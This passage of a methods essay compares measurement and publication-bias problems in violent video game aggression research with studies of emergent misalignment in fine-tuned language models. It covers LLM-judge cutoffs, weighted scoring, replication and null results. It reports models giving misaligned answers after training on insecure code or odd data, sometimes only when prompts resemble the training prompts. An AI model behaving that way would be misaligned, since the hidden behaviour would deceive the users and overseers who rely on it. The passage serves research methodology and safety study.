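Multiple testing probably doesn't explain the result for loud settings, which would remain significant after a correction for 13 tests. The violent version may really have led people to use both ends of the scale more. The data can't show whether that counts as aggression, because the answer depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

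Results in the other two experiments varied less. One had 214 participants, and none of its 13 scores showed a significant effect of violence, although the p-values ranged from 0.070 to 0.934. The other compared 76 people who had won or lost a football video game. They could set only the duration, so only six scores applied, and one of these showed a significant effect.

Hyatt, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, cite a later count of over 150 scoring methods. They reanalysed four samples with 600 people in total and found that the choice of method changed the relation between aggression scores and personality fairly little, especially for traits closely related to aggression, such as psychopathy.

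Wayne Warburton and Brad Bushman defended the task in *The competitive reaction time task* (2019). They argue that its flexibility is useful because researchers ask different questions. A study of unprovoked aggression, for example, needs a different score from a study of revenge. They see little evidence of misuse and cite Hyatt and colleagues in support of the task's validity. They agree that researchers can increase confidence in their results by publishing an analysis plan in advance.

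The findings of Elson and colleagues and of Hyatt and colleagues are compatible. People with very different personalities may differ in their noise settings under any scoring method. A few minutes of play probably has a much smaller effect, so a modest change in the estimate can determine whether it is significant. Hyatt later wrote in *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science* that the choice of score "can meaningfully change conclusions".

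Elson and colleagues believe that most researchers modify the task in good faith. But unless researchers record their reason for choosing a score before they have the data, readers can't tell whether they chose it for a good reason or because it gave the result they wanted. Experimenters can also design the task so that there are fewer ways to score it. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, for example, participants could set only the loudness of the noise, and every blast lasted two seconds.

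### A score of exactly 30

Researchers who use an LLM judge face the same problem. In studies of emergent misalignment, the judge usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits human values. Researchers then count low-scoring answers as misaligned, usually with a cutoff of 30, but they also have to decide whether a score of exactly 30 counts.

Gupta and colleagues tried both rules on answers from a model that another group had trained on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.87% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.00% when a score of 30 also counted. Only the rule changed, so about 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30, presumably because the judge tends to give round numbers.

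Five invented answers show how this happens:

| Answer | Judge's most likely score | Misaligned if below 30 | Misaligned if 30 or below | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| B | 30 | No | Yes | 29 |
| C | 30 | No | Yes | 31 |
| D | 60 | No | No | 58 |
| E | 90 | No | No | 88 |

One rule gives a misalignment rate of 20% and the other gives 60%. The last column uses more of the judge's output. A judge is itself a language model, so it assigns a probability p(s) to every possible score s, and researchers can average over them:

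Weighted score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose the judge assigns answer B a probability of 30% for a score of 20, 50% for 30 and 20% for 40. The weighted score is 6 + 15 + 8 = 29. Weighted scores are rarely exactly 30, so both rules now give a rate of 40%. For the legal dataset, both rules gave a rate of 32.71%.

Weighting removes the ties, but it doesn't show that 30 is the right cutoff. Only one of answers B and C counts, though they are almost equally bad.

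The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. With the stricter rule, the model trained on unpopular tastes had a misalignment rate of 3.72% when GPT-4o mini was the judge and 8.02% when GPT-5 mini was. A difference between two studies' rates may therefore be due to their using different judges.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. Under every combination of judge and rule that Gupta and colleagues tried, the model trained on unpopular tastes had a higher rate than the one trained on questions about manure and stool samples, although the gap ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. If two separate studies had tested these models under different rules, the order could have reversed. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the unpopular-tastes model had a rate of 3.72% under the strict rule, while the other had 6.78% under the lenient one.

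*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides a larger test of whether rankings hold when the scoring rules change. It ranked eight models by how much harmful training changed their behaviour, then repeated the ranking with 15 combinations of cutoffs for misalignment and coherence. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.984, and in the worst case two neighbouring models swapped places. The order was also the same with either of the study's two judges.

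This is good evidence that a ranking can survive changes in scoring, but the conditions were favourable because the study used weighted scores and its models ranged from almost no change to more than half of the largest possible change. Data ablations often compare two models that are much closer together.

Changing the questions had a bigger effect than changing the cutoffs. The same study ranked the 13 training datasets using the usual eight open-ended questions, and again using the average change across eight kinds of bad behaviour. The two rankings differed on which dataset was worse for 21% of the pairs of datasets. A research team could therefore report its results under every reasonable cutoff and still reach a conclusion that depends on its choice of questions.

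### How selective publication inflates an average

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published than studies without them. Suppose a violent game raises aggression by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error of each team's estimate is √(2/50), or 0.2, so an estimate has to exceed about 0.39, nearly four times the true effect, to be statistically significant.

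About 7% of the teams will get such an estimate, mostly by luck. Their average estimate is

δ + SE × φ(c) / [1 − Φ(c)], with c = 1.96 − δ/SE

where δ is the true effect, φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of c. For these numbers the average is 0.48. If journals published only significant increases, the literature would overstate the effect almost fivefold. If they also published one in five of the other studies, the average would be 0.19, still nearly twice the true effect.

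A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, can't correct for publication bias by including more published studies. The margin of error shrinks, but the average stays too high. Flexible scoring makes the problem worse, because a team that finds no effect on its main score can try others until it gets a result that a journal will accept.

Selective publication does leave a trace. With 500 people per group instead of 50, the average significant estimate would be 0.17, much closer to the true 0.1. Small studies exaggerate more because only a very large estimate from them can be significant. Statisticians can look for this pattern by fitting a line through the published estimates:

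Estimate = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

β₀ is the predicted result of a study so large that its standard error is zero. The method assumes that small studies find larger effects because of selection. But small studies may also use more intense games or more sensitive tests, and then the method would correct too much. An older method, trim-and-fill, looks for a lopsided spread of results and adds imaginary studies to balance it. It often corrects too little.

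### Pooled evidence on violent games

The argument about these corrections became important because of a 2010 meta-analysis by Craig Anderson and colleagues, which covered more than 130,000 participants. They concluded that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings. They used trim-and-fill and found little publication bias.

In 2017 Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed the same data with newer methods and found substantial publication bias in the experiments on aggressive behaviour and feelings. After they corrected for it, the effect on behaviour in experiments was very small. The experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated as methodologically best showed stronger signs of bias than the others, perhaps because significant results had made them seem better designed. The surveys showed little bias.

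Sven Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied that the newer methods might not suit these data. They ran a wider range of corrections, checked for the influence of outliers, and concluded that the effects were not very small. Both positions are reasonable, because the corrections rely on assumptions that nobody can check without seeing the unpublished studies, and different corrections often give different results when studies vary a lot. The experiments in the 2010 collection therefore don't support a precise estimate. New experiments that journals agree to publish regardless of the result would be more informative than another correction of the old ones.

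Other researchers pooled different studies. In 2015 Christopher Ferguson combined 101 studies of children and adolescents. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that followed young people over time and measured physical aggression. In 2020 Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Ferguson pooled 28 samples from such long-term studies. The estimates below are correlations or similar measures, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

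| Meta-analysis | Studies | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Best experiments | 0.21 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Best one-time surveys | 0.26 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Best long-term studies | 0.20 |
| Ferguson | Children and adolescents | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues | Long-term, adjusted for earlier aggression | 0.11 |
| Prescott and colleagues | Long-term, with further adjustments | 0.08 |
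| Drummond and colleagues | Long-term | 0.06 |

If half of a group played violent games and the correlation between playing and aggression were 0.21, the average player would be more aggressive than 67% of the non-players. With a correlation of 0.06, the average player would be more aggressive than 55% of them.

Much of the gap between the estimates probably comes from what the researchers adjusted for. Anderson and colleagues' figure of 0.20 for long-term studies is a raw correlation, so it includes any tendency of aggressive children to choose violent games. Prescott and colleagues adjusted for how aggressive the children already were, and Ferguson also preferred adjusted estimates. Critics objected that different studies adjust for different things, which makes their average hard to interpret. Adjusting for a child's earlier aggression can also remove part of a real effect, if early exposure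 had already made the child more aggressive.

For long-term studies, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to interpret small effects. Prescott and colleagues treated an estimate of about 0.1 as support for the claim that violent games increase physical aggression. Drummond and colleagues regarded estimates below 0.1 as too small to distinguish from errors in method, and reported that better studies found smaller effects.

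In *Finding common ground in meta-analysis "wars" on violent video games* (2019), Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele looked at the whole spread of effects in the competing meta-analyses instead of asking only whether the average was significant. They concluded that all the meta-analyses suggest violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the vast majority of settings, and that the increase is almost always quite small. This is a fair description of the size of the relation, but it is less convincing as a claim about cause, because much of the evidence comes from surveys, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between children who choose violent games and those who don't.

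The American Psychological Association's official position has moved towards this description. In a 2015 resolution, it linked violent games to more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings and to less empathy, but said there was too little evidence about criminal violence. In 2020 it reaffirmed the resolution, describing a small, reliable association with aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, and warned more clearly against blaming violence on games. The evidence had not changed much, but a newspaper reader in 2015 could easily have taken "aggression" to mean assault, and the 2020 examples made that misreading less likely.

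### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Preregistration discourages researchers from choosing a score because it gives the result they want. The journal's commitment removes its reason to prefer positive results.

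In a 2019 registered report on violent games, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and the same number of parents or carers. The teenagers named the games they had played recently, and the researchers used official age ratings to measure how violent those games were. Because the carers reported the teenagers' aggressive behaviour over the past month, teenagers who exaggerate both their gaming and their fighting could not create a false link. Przybylski and Weinstein found no significant relation between playing violent games and aggression.

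In a sample of this size, the margin of error for a correlation is about ±0.06. The study is strong evidence against a correlation of 0.26, the figure from the best one-time surveys in Anderson and colleagues' meta-analysis, but it can't clearly distinguish Ferguson's 0.06 from zero. Carers also don't see everything teenagers do, and a survey at a single point in time can't detect an effect that builds up over years.

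Registration seems to change what gets published. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The main hypothesis received support in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the difference, but 96% is far too high for a field that often tests small effects with small samples.

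### Repeating experiments on training data

There are still too few comparable studies of training data to measure publication bias the way Hilgard and colleagues did for video game research. But the bias could arise, because a laboratory can train models on several corpora and report only the one with an interesting result. Suppose a corpus raises misaligned answers by 5 percentage points, and many teams each train one model with it and one without. If the standard error is 7.1 points, as in the earlier example of single runs, the statistically significant increases would average about 17 points, more than three times the true effect.

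Researchers on training data have an advantage over psychologists in replication because they can share their corpus, models and test answers. For example, OpenAI tested the documents that Tice and colleagues had released and found a similar but smaller effect on the original questions. This is evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one laboratory, but it doesn't show why the effect was smaller, because OpenAI used a different model, fewer tokens and different later training. An exact repeat with new random seeds would be less exciting to publish, but it would show whether the original filtering result was luck.

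Gupta and colleagues' two experiments on harmless training data were also replications of earlier work. Woodruff had reported misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, and Jonathan Bostock had reported it after training on harmless answers about excrement. Both reports were informal online posts, so the successful replications gave them much firmer support.

**Null results.** *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to publish experiments that find no effect. The original paper on emergent misalignment included a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes, and models trained on it had seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original paper, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, for example by stating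 an educational purpose.

The researchers found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they told the models to format their answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. They trained at least three models on each mixture, so a single unusual run can't explain the difference.

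The earlier null result was therefore accurate for the questions the researchers asked, but it didn't show that the training was harmless. Retesting also carries a risk, because someone who tries hundreds of prompts will eventually find one that makes almost any model misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues had a good reason for choosing the cues they added, which came from the training data. A sceptic would still want the same prompts tested on models trained only on harmless data, and one of their training mixtures did contain no insecure code.

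*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also reports a null result. For one of its eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, training on harmful data raised the rate of bad behaviour only from 13.5% to 13.7%. The study suggests that the small adapter the researchers trained may have had limited influence on this model because it left an important part of the model's architecture unchanged. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to full training. Leaving the model out would have hidden this possible limitation of the method from readers.

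**Access to the same tools.** Even with the code, other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on a commercial model if the developer withdraws or changes it. Using commercial models as judges to score answers causes a similar problem. Weighted scoring requires the judge's probabilities for many possible scores, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that newer OpenAI models return at most five probabilities, or none. The study therefore used an older OpenAI model and an open model from Meta, which anyone can keep a copy of and use to rescore the answers years later.

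Researchers can also publish every answer their models gave, along with the scores, so that other teams can try new judges and cutoffs without training any models. Elson and colleagues could compare 13 scores only because they had the raw noise settings from their own experiments, not just the published averages.

**Preregistration.** Machine learning researchers preregister their experiments much less often than psychologists do, but some fix parts of the design in advance. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the researchers decided beforehand to use the most recent suitable model from each of four families, then added four more models to cover a range of sizes. Such a rule prevents researchers from choosing the models that show the largest effect.

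A full plan for a data ablation would list the text to remove, the replacement text, the number of seeds and the main test. It would also specify the judge, the cutoff and which saved copy of each model to test, since scores change during training. If the team expects an effect only after post-training, it should record that in the plan, because testing both before and after post-training gives the team two chances to find an effect.

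The plan would cost very little compared with the training runs, and it need not prevent exploration. Gupta and colleagues accept that researchers have to explore before they know what to test, but they want papers to distinguish exploration from hypothesis testing. A team could explore with small models, register the most promising comparison, and spend its budget on a few large runs to test it.

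### When to act on weak evidence

Replication takes time, and the possible harms from AI are serious. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, demanding strong evidence can be reckless if missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm. Companies used calls for more research to delay rules on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Risks from AI that behaves deceptively are especially easy to neglect because they are new and hard to measure.

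Gupta and colleagues still object to describing weak evidence as settled, because exaggerated claims draw limited money and attention away from other dangers, and people stop listening to researchers who repeatedly raise false alarms. Some measures, such as documentation, outside evaluation and incident reports, also don't depend on a settled answer.

The argument for precaution is strongest when a measure is cheap and people know which direction is safer. Suppose a developer is considering whether to filter some kind of text. Let p be the probability that filtering prevents a loss of H, q the probability that it makes the model worse and causes a loss of B, and C the cost of the filter. Filtering is worthwhile if

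pH > qB + C

If H is $100 million, C is $1 million and q is zero, a 10% chance that the filter helps is more than enough to justify filtering. If there is also a 10% chance that the filter causes a loss of $100 million, the developer should not filter.

With tobacco, q was close to zero, because nobody had good reason to think that quitting smoking would cause cancer. But q may not be small for training data, since in both the 4chan study and the experiment by Tice and colleagues, some models trained on extra bad text behaved better after post-training. A developer who filters out such text as a precaution could therefore make the model less safe, so research that reduces the uncertainty about q is worth funding even if the danger is urgent.

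The cost C also includes effects on people. A filter inside a company hardly restricts anyone. Discouraging people from writing about the dangers of AI would do much more harm, since their warnings may be useful to readers and policymakers. California's law on violent games failed partly because restricting speech required better evidence than a parent needs to take a game away.

False alarms can also hurt individuals. Elson and colleagues describe a multiple-murder trial in which the defence paid a prominent media violence researcher to testify. The researcher argued that one of the victims, a teenager, had committed the murders, partly because he had played digital games.
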